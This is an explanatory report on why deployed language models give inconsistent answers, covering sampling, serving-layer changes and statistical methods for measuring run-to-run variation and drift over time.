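# Behavioural drift and inconsistency in deployed language models: what is known and how it is measured

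## What drift and inconsistency mean in a deployed language model

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Its developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Most people use these models through apps such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Software developers use them through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A deployed model is one that the public or paying customers can use in either way.

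A deployed model may answer the same question differently when a user asks it again a minute later, rephrases it, raises it at the end of a long conversation, or returns to it after a month. Writers call this inconsistency, instability, nondeterminism or drift, and often use one of these words for several different things. Telling these things apart requires some knowledge of how a model produces an answer.

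### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude. Raschka (2026) illustrates how a model generates text with the phrase "The capital of Germany is". Software converts the phrase into five numbers, one per token. The model computes a score for each token that could come next, a further step turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Over many draws, "Berlin" would come up most of the time. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the process with six tokens.

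A language model's next word is rarely certain. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey", where a random number determines which word the model uses. Either word would do. But each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early random choice can affect much of the text that follows. A reply about a career decision that happens to open with "Congratulations" will probably continue differently from one that opens with "Before you sign".

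Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides every score by the temperature before it turns the scores into probabilities. For a token with score z_i at temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If a model is choosing between two tokens and the first scores one point higher, the model picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so by convention the software takes the most likely token. Even then, Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs because of how the servers do arithmetic.

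Users cannot change the temperature on many current models, so they cannot follow the old advice to set it to zero. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default.

A model also keeps no memory from one call to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". In its example, a knock-knock joke, the developer's program has to send "knock knock", the model's "Who's there?" and the user's "Orange" together to get the next line. Chat apps send the earlier messages automatically, out of the user's sight. The context window limits how much text one request can involve, including the input, the output and any reasoning the model writes before its answer. One 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a context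 window of 128,000 tokens, and Anthropic's release notes list one million for Claude Fable 5.2.

### One request, from the app to the answer

Suppose a user asks a chat app, "I have a job offer in another city at 15% more pay. Should I accept?" Several layers lie between that message and the reply, and most can change while the model stays the same.

Before a user's message reaches the model, the app gathers the earlier turns of the conversation and may add saved memories, files or search results. Users can switch some of these additions on or off, but they rarely see the full text that goes to the model. That text usually includes a system prompt, which University of Virginia Research Computing defines as a hidden prompt that sets rules for the whole conversation. OpenAI writes this prompt for ChatGPT, and developers write it for the products they build on the API. According to its *Model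 Release Notes*, OpenAI updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026 to make the model's default personality more conversational. Users who missed the announcement would have noticed at most a change of tone.

Which model answers depends on the model identifier, the name a user or developer calls it by. In ChatGPT it also depends on the user's plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026 assign GPT-6 Sol to the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and GPT-6 Luna to the Free and Go plans, so two users who ask the same question may get answers from different models. The model can also change partway through a conversation. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations moved automatically to its successors.

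In an API, the identifier may refer to a fixed snapshot, meaning one frozen set of weights (the numbers the model learned in training), or it may be an alias that the provider can point at newer versions. OpenAI repointed its alias `chat-latest` in June, August and October 2026, and it recommends other models for production use. A developer-forum thread, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes OpenAI's explanation from 2023 that `gpt-4-0314` was a stable version while `gpt-4` pointed to the latest one.

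A model's name does not reliably indicate whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two.

Routers, which send each request to one of several models, and safety filters can then override the choice of model. In October 2025 OpenAI described a router that sent the sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a different model from the one handling the rest. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Anthropic makes its switches more visible. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, automatic filters check every request to its Fable models and may pass a flagged one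 to an Opus model. The app shows a notice, labels the reply, and stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Text that the user never typed, such as a memory or a web page, can trigger a switch.

The next factor is the reasoning setting, which determines whether the model reasons before it answers and for how long. ChatGPT users can choose among five levels on a slider, though The Decoder, in *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, doubts that this will help much because few people used the earlier model switcher. The provider decides how much reasoning each level gives. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the reasoning at the Standard and Light levels of GPT-5.2 Thinking and, by mistake, at the Extended level too. It restored Extended on 4 February, so for more than three weeks people who had chosen that level got less reasoning under the same label.

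In a hosted service, only the provider can change the model's weights, by training it further. The weights run on hardware whose load and numerical precision the user never sees. Sampling code then draws the tokens, and that code can change too. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic extended its text watermark to three older models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The watermark replaces the ordinary random numbers used to draw each token with ones that depend on a secret key and the preceding words. Anthropic says readers cannot tell the difference. Filters may also stop a reply after it has begun.

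The serving layer is everything between the user and the model's weights. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model identifier stay fixed, but makes no such promise about the router, the safety filters or the sampling logic. According to Anthropic's documentation, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts to behave differently. A developer who pins a snapshot therefore fixes only the weights, and relies on the provider's promise that they stay the same.

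### Four kinds of variation

*Run-to-run variation* is the difference between a model's answers to the same prompt under the same settings. For example, someone might send the job question 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and get 14 replies in favour of accepting and 6 against. Only the random draws and the state of the servers would differ between runs.

*Wording sensitivity* is how much a model's answers differ when prompts ask the same thing in a different form, order or format. For example, the user might ask "Would I be wrong to turn this down?", or mention the move before the pay. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test suite for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), lists paraphrases, reordered constraints, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections among the things real users often produce. An agent can perform consistently on identical inputs and still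 fail when the wording changes, so consistency across repeated runs is no evidence of consistency across wordings. Run-to-run variation also complicates the measurement, because single answers to two wordings may differ even when the wording has no effect.

*Within-conversation drift* is a change in behaviour as a single conversation or agent session grows longer. For example, a user might ask for advice about a job offer, spend forty messages complaining about their current employer, and then ask again. The model's weights are the same both times, but the second time its input also includes the whole conversation so far. Different advice may be justified if the user has supplied new facts, but it is harder to defend if the conversation has only become longer and changed in mood.

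*Drift over time* is a change in a service's behaviour between calendar dates that is larger than its run-to-run variation. If 14 of 20 replies favoured accepting in March and 12 of 20 do in September, the service may not have changed, since chance alone commonly produces a gap of about three between two such batches. Chance would rarely produce a fall to 3 of 20. Getting opposite advice after asking once in March and once in September shows almost nothing about whether the service changed.

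### Consistency and correctness

None of these definitions covers the quality of the advice. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) separate consistency from accuracy, since a model can be consistently wrong, or accurate on average but unstable across repetitions. If the job offer is a scam, a model that recommends it 20 times out of 20 is perfectly consistent. A model that spots the scam 18 times out of 20 is less consistent but much better, although it still fails to warn two users.

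Consistency is also separate from ability in tests of agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of outcomes so that an agent gets full marks if it always succeeds or always fails at a task, and zero if it succeeds half the time. Across the 15 models tested, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

Consistency can be measured without an answer key. An evaluator can count how often a model changes its advice about whether someone should take a job, even though there is no reference answer to check the advice against. A high consistency score does not establish that the advice is good, since a prompt change that makes every reply agree may only have made the model repeat one mistake.

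### When variation is welcome and when it does harm

Run-to-run variation is useful when someone wants ten different opening lines for a story, and a higher temperature exists partly to provide it. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that takes the same path every time may be less desirable in open-ended creative work. Change over time can also be welcome. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna interpreted images. The fix improved results without changing the models' names, and OpenAI advised customers who relied on images to rerun their evaluations.

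The harm is easiest to see where people act on a single answer. Lee and Park mention a medical assistant that gives different triage advice for the same symptoms, a legal assistant that changes its interpretation of the same statute, and a financial assistant that changes its risk recommendation. How much this matters depends partly on whether someone checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, borrows the idea of a "variance budget", the amount of variation an application can tolerate, and cites a proposed limit of 5% either way for generated financial figures.

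Researchers who run a study on an alias cannot repeat it once the provider points the alias to a different snapshot. Using a specific snapshot is safer, but snapshots don't last forever. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire the Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot from its API two months later.

### Other meanings of "drift"

In older machine learning the usual term is *concept drift*, which Nicholson describes as a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the targets it should predict. For example, a bank trains a fraud detector on one year's transactions, fraudsters find new methods, and verdicts that used to be right become wrong even though the detector has not changed. Similarly, a fixed snapshot of a language model may keep judging job offers by the salaries of its training years. Drift over time, as defined above, differs from concept drift because the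 service itself changes, so its answers can change even if the facts and the question do not.

Researchers who study language models also use "drift" in other senses. Nicholson uses "baseline behavioural drift" for the variation between repeats of one prompt, with no passage of time involved, and "behavioural drift" in the same paper for progressive change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses the word for a change in a model's disposition, its stable tendency to do things such as refuse dangerous requests. This change typically follows further training, and it can become drift over time if a provider serves the retrained model under an old name.

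In this report, "drift" means only change during a conversation or between dates. Drift in Kaplan's sense appears with the word "disposition". Nicholson's repeats count as run-to-run variation, regardless of the paper's title.

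## How variation between answers is measured

By the definition above, a service has drifted only if its behaviour changed between two dates by more than its run-to-run variation. Applying this definition requires a measure of how much a set of answers varies and a way to judge whether two sets differ by more than chance. The choice of measure matters because the same replies can look almost perfectly consistent by one measure and completely inconsistent by another.

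### Measures for decisions

Suppose a researcher sends the job-offer question to a model ten times and sorts the replies by the action they recommend. Seven recommend accepting (action A), two recommend declining (B) and one recommends waiting (C).

The simplest summary is the *share of the commonest answer*. If n_k of the N replies choose action k, then

commonest share = max_k n_k / N

which is 0.70 here. Anyone can understand it, but it ignores how the remaining replies split, and it flatters small samples. A model that picked among the three actions entirely at random would still average 0.49 over ten runs, because some action usually comes out ahead by luck.

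*Pairwise agreement* is the chance that two replies drawn from the set recommend the same action:

pairwise agreement = Σ_k n_k(n_k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Ten replies make 45 pairs. The seven A's form 21 matching pairs and the two B's form one, so agreement is 22/45, or 0.49. This is much lower than 0.70, the share of replies that gave the most common answer, though both figures describe the same ten replies. Agreement is also closer to what users experience, since two people who each ask once will get different advice about half the time.

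*Shannon entropy* measures how evenly the replies spread over the actions. With p_k as the share of replies that choose action k,

H = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

The three terms are 0.36, 0.46 and 0.33, which add up to 1.16 bits before rounding. Entropy is zero when every reply agrees and highest when all actions are equally common. With three actions the maximum is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so the example's entropy is 0.73 of the maximum. This fraction depends on how many actions the researcher lists. If the list had included a fourth action that appeared in no reply, the fraction for the same ten replies would be 0.58.

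All three measures describe the spread within one set of replies, and none depends on which action is most common. If seven of ten replies favoured accepting in March and seven of ten favoured declining in September, with the other three split two and one both times, all three values would be the same in both months.

A *flip rate* does register a reversal. The researcher matches answers in advance, for example by asking the same question in two wordings or on two dates, and counts the pairs that disagree:

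flip rate = matched pairs with different decisions / all matched pairs

An unchanged model can also have a high flip rate. If a model gives three possible answers to a question with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two independent answers will differ 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 46% of the time. A researcher who asked an unchanged model many such questions once in March and once in September would see nearly half the answers flip.

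For test sets with many questions, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, introduced the *total agreement rate*:

TAR@N = questions on which all N answers are identical / all questions

The measure has two versions. TARr@N compares the raw text, character by character, and TARa@N compares only the answer that a program extracts from the text, so that "The answer is a)" matches "a) is the answer". The two scores can differ greatly. On a multiple-choice task about humorous edits to band names and film titles, GPT-4o picked the same option in all ten runs on 95.2% of the questions, but it did not produce ten identical texts for any question. A person reading the replies would call GPT-4o consistent, but a program that searches each reply for a fixed phrase might fail repeatedly.

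Total agreement is a strict standard, since one different answer in ten runs counts as much as five. TAR also falls as N grows. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, all the answers will match in 77% of five-run sets but only 60% of ten-run sets, so a TAR@5 from one study is not comparable with a TAR@10 from another.

### Measures for text

Much of what models write has no fixed list of options. The cheapest way to compare two such texts is word overlap, usually the *Jaccard similarity*, which divides the number of distinct words the texts share by the number of distinct words in either:

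J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two replies to the job question can give opposite advice in nearly the same words. "You should accept the offer, because the higher pay will cover the move" and "You should not accept the offer, because the higher pay will not cover the move" share 11 of their 12 distinct words, a similarity of 0.92. A third reply, "Take it: the raise is worth relocating for", agrees with the first but has a similarity of only 0.06 to it.

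Nicholson averages Jaccard similarity over all pairs of runs and also reports the *unique-output fraction*, the number of distinct texts divided by the number of runs. Nicholson treats these lexical measures as a conservative lower bound on drift, but also notes that they count harmless paraphrase as drift. They therefore can't be a lower bound on changes of substance. The unique-output fraction also depends on the number of runs. Ten identical replies score 0.1, and a hundred score 0.01.

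*Embedding similarity* is meant to solve the paraphrase problem. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, intended to represent its meaning, and then computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Texts that make the same point in different words should score close to 1, but texts on the same subject that reach opposite conclusions may too, since the formula gives no special weight to the word "not". The score also depends on the embedding model, so *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, uses three. It also cites an earlier study in which the answers to five repeats of the same question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.54. Readers cannot judge whether 0.54 is high or low without knowing how similar the answers to different questions were under the same embedding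 model.

When each reply yields a number, such as a score from 1 to 10 for how strongly it recommends the job, researchers can use the *intraclass correlation*. It is the share of total variance that comes from differences between questions, with the remainder coming from differences between runs:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

If the researcher averages n runs per question, the second term in the denominator shrinks to σ²_within / n and reliability improves. For the number of brands named per answer, Żatuchin found a reliability of 0.96 at five runs across 250 distinct questions. Across five versions of a single question about gifts, it was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.52. The two datasets differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that varied questions have very different typical answers, so the noise between runs is small relative to the differences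 between questions. An intraclass correlation therefore describes a model together with a set of questions, and a researcher can raise it by choosing more varied questions.

Those figures come from a corrected version of the paper. Żatuchin, whose company sells a product built on the protocol, withdrew the original recommendations on how many runs to use because they were based on synthetic data.

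### Telling change from noise

Suppose a model recommended accepting the job in 7 of 10 runs in March and in 5 of 10 in September. A statistician would compare the difference with its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for a share p measured over n independent answers, and for the difference between two such shares:

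SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

SE_diff = √(SE_March² + SE_September²)

The two standard errors are 0.145 and 0.158, which combine to give a standard error of 0.214 for the difference. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed fall, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 62 points to a rise of 22 points.

How many runs would be enough? Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the test's *power*) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of runs needed on each side is then roughly

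n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 70% to 50%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 runs a side. With ten runs a side, the test would detect a true fall of that size only about 15% of the time. A fall from 70% to 60% needs about 350 runs a side, because halving the change roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free software library that does this calculation. Counts carry more information than yes-or-no decisions, but five runs are too few even for counts. In Żatuchin's simulations, five runs detected a large difference in the number of brands named only 15 to 19% of the time, and reaching 80% power took 15 to 25 runs.

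These formulas assume that runs are independent and that the servers add no variation. To check this with a *null test*, the researcher takes two samples from the same unchanged model and computes the same statistic as in the real comparison, as Kaplan does for every model before comparing any two. If the flip rate is 50% between March and September but 46% between two March samples, most of the apparent drift is noise. On a live service, two samples taken within the same hour may miss variation caused by changing server load, but two taken a week apart may fall on either side of a real update.

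Ninety runs on each side of a comparison would establish a change on one question. A claim about a model's career advice in general needs many questions, however often each one is repeated. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the variation between repeated answers prediction noise and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. Miller calculates how much repeats help in a simple case, where answers are right or wrong and the questions' difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking six times cuts it by five ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. In AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST likewise separates accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on the wider class of questions the benchmark represents, and shows that the two need different estimates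 of uncertainty.

Comparing the two versions on the same questions recovers much of the lost precision. Some questions draw a "yes" from almost any model, and a paired comparison cancels out that shared tendency. Miller shows that the variance of the difference falls by 2 Cov(x_A, x_B) / n, where x_A and x_B are the two versions' expected scores on a question and n is the number of questions. For evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5 between the versions and no prediction noise, that halves the variance. (Miller's paper puts the reduction at a third, but its own formula gives a half.)

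For yes-or-no decisions the standard paired test is McNemar's, which uses only the questions on which the decision flipped. Suppose 100 different job offers go to a model once in March and once in September. On 25 of them the advice changes from accept to decline, and on 5 it changes from decline to accept. With b and c as the two counts,

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 19² / 30 = 12.0

and chance would produce a value that large about once in 2,000 times. Random flips should go both ways about equally often, so the lopsidedness is the evidence. The pairs must be questions, however. The third run in March has no special connection with the third run in September, and matching runs by number gains nothing.

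Paraphrases raise the opposite problem, because researchers may count them as more evidence than they are. Six rewordings of one question tend to get similar answers, so they form a *cluster*. If each cluster has m members whose answers correlate at ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers. For six paraphrases with a correlation of 0.4, that factor is 3. Miller's closest real example is MGSM, a test made of 250 school maths problems in ten languages. The standard error was 0.86 points when its 2,500 items were treated as independent and 1.62 when each problem was treated as a cluster, so the 2,500 items give about as much information as 700 independent ones. On a reading test in which many questions share a passage, the clustered error was three times the error calculated by assuming independence. Researchers usually account for clustering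 by resampling whole clusters when estimating uncertainty, a method included in Chandrahas's library.

A finding of "no change" also needs a confidence interval. If 7 of 10 runs favour accepting on both dates, the observed difference is zero, but its 90% confidence interval runs from −34 to +34 percentage points. With 63 of 90 runs on both dates, it runs from −11 to +11. The interval is conventionally 90% because the researcher tests for a rise and a fall separately, at 5% each. Its limits are called *equivalence bounds*, and a reader can decide whether an undetected change of that size would matter. Before collecting data, a researcher can also calculate the smallest change the design would detect with 80% power, which is 2.8 standard errors. With ten runs on each date and a starting rate of 70%, that is about 57 points.

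Anyone who makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. Chandrahas took the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and corrected for all 36 possible comparisons between them. Three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were no longer statistically significant, even though the exam has 14,042 questions.

### Testing what an endpoint serves

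The methods above detect a change only if they ask about the behaviour that changed. Researchers have therefore developed tests for *any* change in what an endpoint (an address at which a provider offers a model) returns. Providers' own labels are a poor substitute for these tests. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, analysed 69,600 observations of `system_fingerprint`, a field OpenAI attaches to replies to identify the configuration behind them. Over two months and six model names, they found no endpoint, including dated snapshots, that was stable enough for the field to serve as a reliable identifier.

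Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set the pattern for much of the later work. Their test uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares how similar answers are within each of two samples with how similar they are across the samples:

MMD = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

In the job-offer example, let P be the ten March replies (seven A, two B, one C) and Q be ten September replies (three A, six B, one C). Two replies have similarity 1 if they recommend the same action and 0 otherwise, so the average similarity within each sample is its pairwise agreement, 0.49 for March and 0.40 for September. Of the 100 pairs with one reply from each month, 34 match, which gives an average similarity of 0.34 between the samples. The MMD is 0.49 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.21. If both samples came from the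 same distribution, the MMD would average zero.

The researcher uses a *permutation test* to check whether 0.21 is large, pooling the twenty replies, splitting them at random into two groups of ten, and recomputing the MMD. About 11% of all possible splits give a value of 0.21 or more, so even a drop from seven acceptances to three would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Gao and colleagues apply this procedure to whole texts. They count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token or character, and average over the prompts, because exact matches between long texts are too rare to be useful. They tried the test on models they had altered, either by watermarking the output or by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save money. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power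 of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

They then audited 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if its output differed from that of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights, and 11 met that criterion. A flagged endpoint does not necessarily perform worse. On a coding task, the size of the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints.

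The *rank-based uniformity test* of Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model and draws 100 answers to the same prompt from it. A scoring rule then measures how unexpected each answer is, by averaging the logarithm of each token's position in the trusted copy's own ranking of likely next tokens. The endpoint's answer gets a percentile rank among the 100. If the endpoint serves the same model, its ranks over many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread, with r_(i) as the i-th smallest of n ranks:

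ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

Zhu and colleagues mixed an altered model's answers into a genuine one's at every rate from 0 to 100% and averaged each test's statistical power over those rates. The rank test's average power was 0.39 and MMD's was 0.21 when the altered model was a version of Google's Gemma 2 quantized to 4 bits. Neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit version. The rank test requires a copy of the model's weights, so it can't be used on Claude or GPT, but MMD can compare a closed service's current output with its earlier output.

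Both tests assume there is one correct way to serve a model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers choose different temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words. To avoid accusing them falsely, an auditor must set a threshold that tolerates all these choices. With such a threshold and 200 requests, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests never detected a provider that sent 10% of requests to a cheaper model.

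API-TAIL first adjusts for the overall temperature of the replies, then counts individual replies that remain very surprising. For the main substitute in each of its four test settings, it detected 10% substitution between 33% and 100% of the time. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints. It failed completely in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model as served by its developer.

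For drift over time the main need is repetition, and that creates its own statistical problem. A monitor that tests an unchanged endpoint every few hours at the 5% level will raise a false alarm about once in twenty tests. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system, Stability Monitor, designed around this. It makes 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and turns the replies into embeddings, which together form a "fingerprint". It then compares each new fingerprint with a baseline by *energy distance*, summed over the prompts:

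E = 2 × average distance between X and Y − average distance within X − average distance within Y

This has the same structure as MMD but uses distances instead of similarities. A permutation test gives a p-value for each comparison, and the system combines the p-values over time into *e-values*. An e-value is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed, so the chance that it reaches 20 is at most 5%. The sequential version of the method keeps this kind of guarantee no matter how often the researcher checks the results. When the evidence passes a set threshold, the system records a change and uses the latest fingerprint as its new baseline.

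In controlled trials, Stability Monitor detected a change of model family, version, serving software or quantization at the next fingerprint, but it took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Among live services, it recorded a change in December 2025 at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. In November 2025, almost every fingerprint of the model Kimi K2 at another provider, DeepInfra, triggered a change event, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, stayed stable. Change events are of little use for describing an endpoint like DeepInfra's, because it may have no stable state.

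Continuous testing also has to be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) puts the yearly cost of its method at $0.14, against $146 for Model Equality Testing, but the method works only where the provider discloses token probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the output text. It searches for "border inputs", very short prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero the model alternates between the two, and a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie. With five such prompts and three samples of each, the method could often detect a single step of further training. Over 23 days it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 live endpoints. The method is sensitive because it uses the prompts on which the model's output changes most easily, so detecting a change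 does not show whether users would notice it.

### When the metric or the judge produces the effect

When Zhu and colleagues audited Mistral 7B on one provider's service, MMD detected a difference in every trial, while the rank test detected one in fewer than a fifth. MMD's result was largely an artifact of formatting. The service omitted the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character one position to the left and disrupted MMD's position-by-position comparison. After the researchers restored the space, MMD's detection rate fell to 21%.

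Setting the temperature to zero to remove noise can also exaggerate or hide changes in a model. Miller advises against it unless temperature zero is what the researcher wants to study. Suppose a model answers with one word and recommends accepting 55% of the time at normal temperature. At zero, it recommends accepting every time. An update that lowers the rate at normal temperature from 55% to 45% would reverse every answer at zero, while a larger drop, from 95% to 55%, would change none of them.

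Many studies use another language model as a judge to sort or score the replies. If the judge's error rates stay constant, its errors mostly make real changes look smaller. For example, if a judge correctly labels 90% of acceptances and wrongly labels 10% of other replies as acceptances, the study will measure a true fall in the acceptance rate from 70% to 50% as a fall from 66% to 50%. Scores can also start too close to the top of the scale to show much improvement. On one of Kaplan's tests, a judge using a seven-point scale gave the top mark to 97% of the baseline model's replies.

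Errors that change along with the model are more dangerous. An update might make replies longer and more hedged without changing the advice, so that 60% still favour accepting. If the judge now identifies only 70% of acceptances, the measured rate drops from 58% to 46%, and the study reports a 12-point drift even though the advice is the same. Having people label a sample of replies from each date, without knowing the dates, would expose the problem. If the judge is a hosted model behind an alias, it can also change between March and September. The researcher can check for this by having the judge score the March replies again in September.

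## Experiments that repeat the same prompt

The simplest experiment on variation is to repeat the same prompt under the same conditions and measure how much the responses differ. Any claimed effect of wording, conversation length or date has to exceed this run-to-run variation, which is larger than many users expect even at a temperature of zero.

### Repeats at temperature zero

Nicholson compared gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI serves through its API, with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model running on a single GPU. He sent each model everyday requests, such as for a haiku about rain or advice on starting a vegetable garden, and repeated each prompt 20 or 30 times. At a temperature of zero, the unique-output fraction averaged 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for Llama, and the average word overlap between replies was 0.89 and 0.97, respectively. At a temperature of 0.7, both models wrote a new text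 almost every time, and the overlap fell to 0.52 and 0.47.

The 0.24 corresponds to about seven distinct texts in 30 runs. Nicholson misreads it as meaning that gpt-4o-mini gives a different output about a quarter of the time. Two runs would differ 37% of the time if one text came up 24 times and six others once each, and nearly 90% of the time if the seven were about equally common.

Atil and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so they could compare answers as well as wording. They ran five models on eight tasks, ten times each, at a temperature of zero and with a fixed seed, which should make the random number generator repeat the same draws. On some tasks, a model's best run scored up to 15 percentage points higher than its worst. The paper also reports a gap of up to 70 points between the share of questions a model got right in at least one run and the share it got right in every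 run. For example, Mixtral-8x7B answered 75 of 100 college mathematics questions correctly at least once in ten runs, but only 3 correctly every time. No single run scored close to either figure, and the median score was 31.5%.

Agreement between runs depended heavily on the task. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about following directions, but on only half of the college mathematics questions. Runs agreed less when outputs were longer, which would be expected if each extra token is another chance to diverge.

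The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less consistent, as some researchers have concluded. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested five models on financial tasks at a temperature of zero. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters (weights) were 100% consistent, while GPT-OSS-120B was 12.5% consistent. The 12.5% figure represents 2 runs out of 16, with a 95% interval from 3.5% to 36%, and one large model isn't enough to establish a rule about size. In the experiment by Atil and colleagues, Llama 3 70B was more consistent than Llama 3 8B on five of the eight tasks when the prompt included examples.

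### Why the text varies when the temperature is zero

With no random draw at a temperature of zero, the text can differ only if the tokens' scores do. Scores can differ because computers round. A floating-point number, the usual way of storing a number that may be very large or very small, keeps a limited number of significant digits. The result of an addition can therefore depend on its order:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

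0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line, 0.1 is so small beside 1e20 that rounding removes it before the subtraction. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The example comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The company also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

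Thinking Machines Lab shows that when a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, it gives exactly the same result every time, because it adds the numbers in a fixed order. The popular explanation for varying outputs, that a GPU adds numbers in whatever order its parallel calculations finish, therefore can't be the main explanation. However, the order can change with the *batch size*, the number of requests the server processes together.

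With a large batch of requests, each GPU core can add up all the numbers for one request by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and then combines their partial totals. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. One core adding them in order gets 1,000 at every step, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000. If two cores each take half the list, one gets 1,000 and the other gets 8, and their total of 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. A user's scores therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

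These differences are usually harmless because the highest-scoring token tends to score well above the next. They matter when two tokens have nearly equal scores. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, the possible values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so a small rounding difference can reverse the order of the two tokens and change the rest of the reply.

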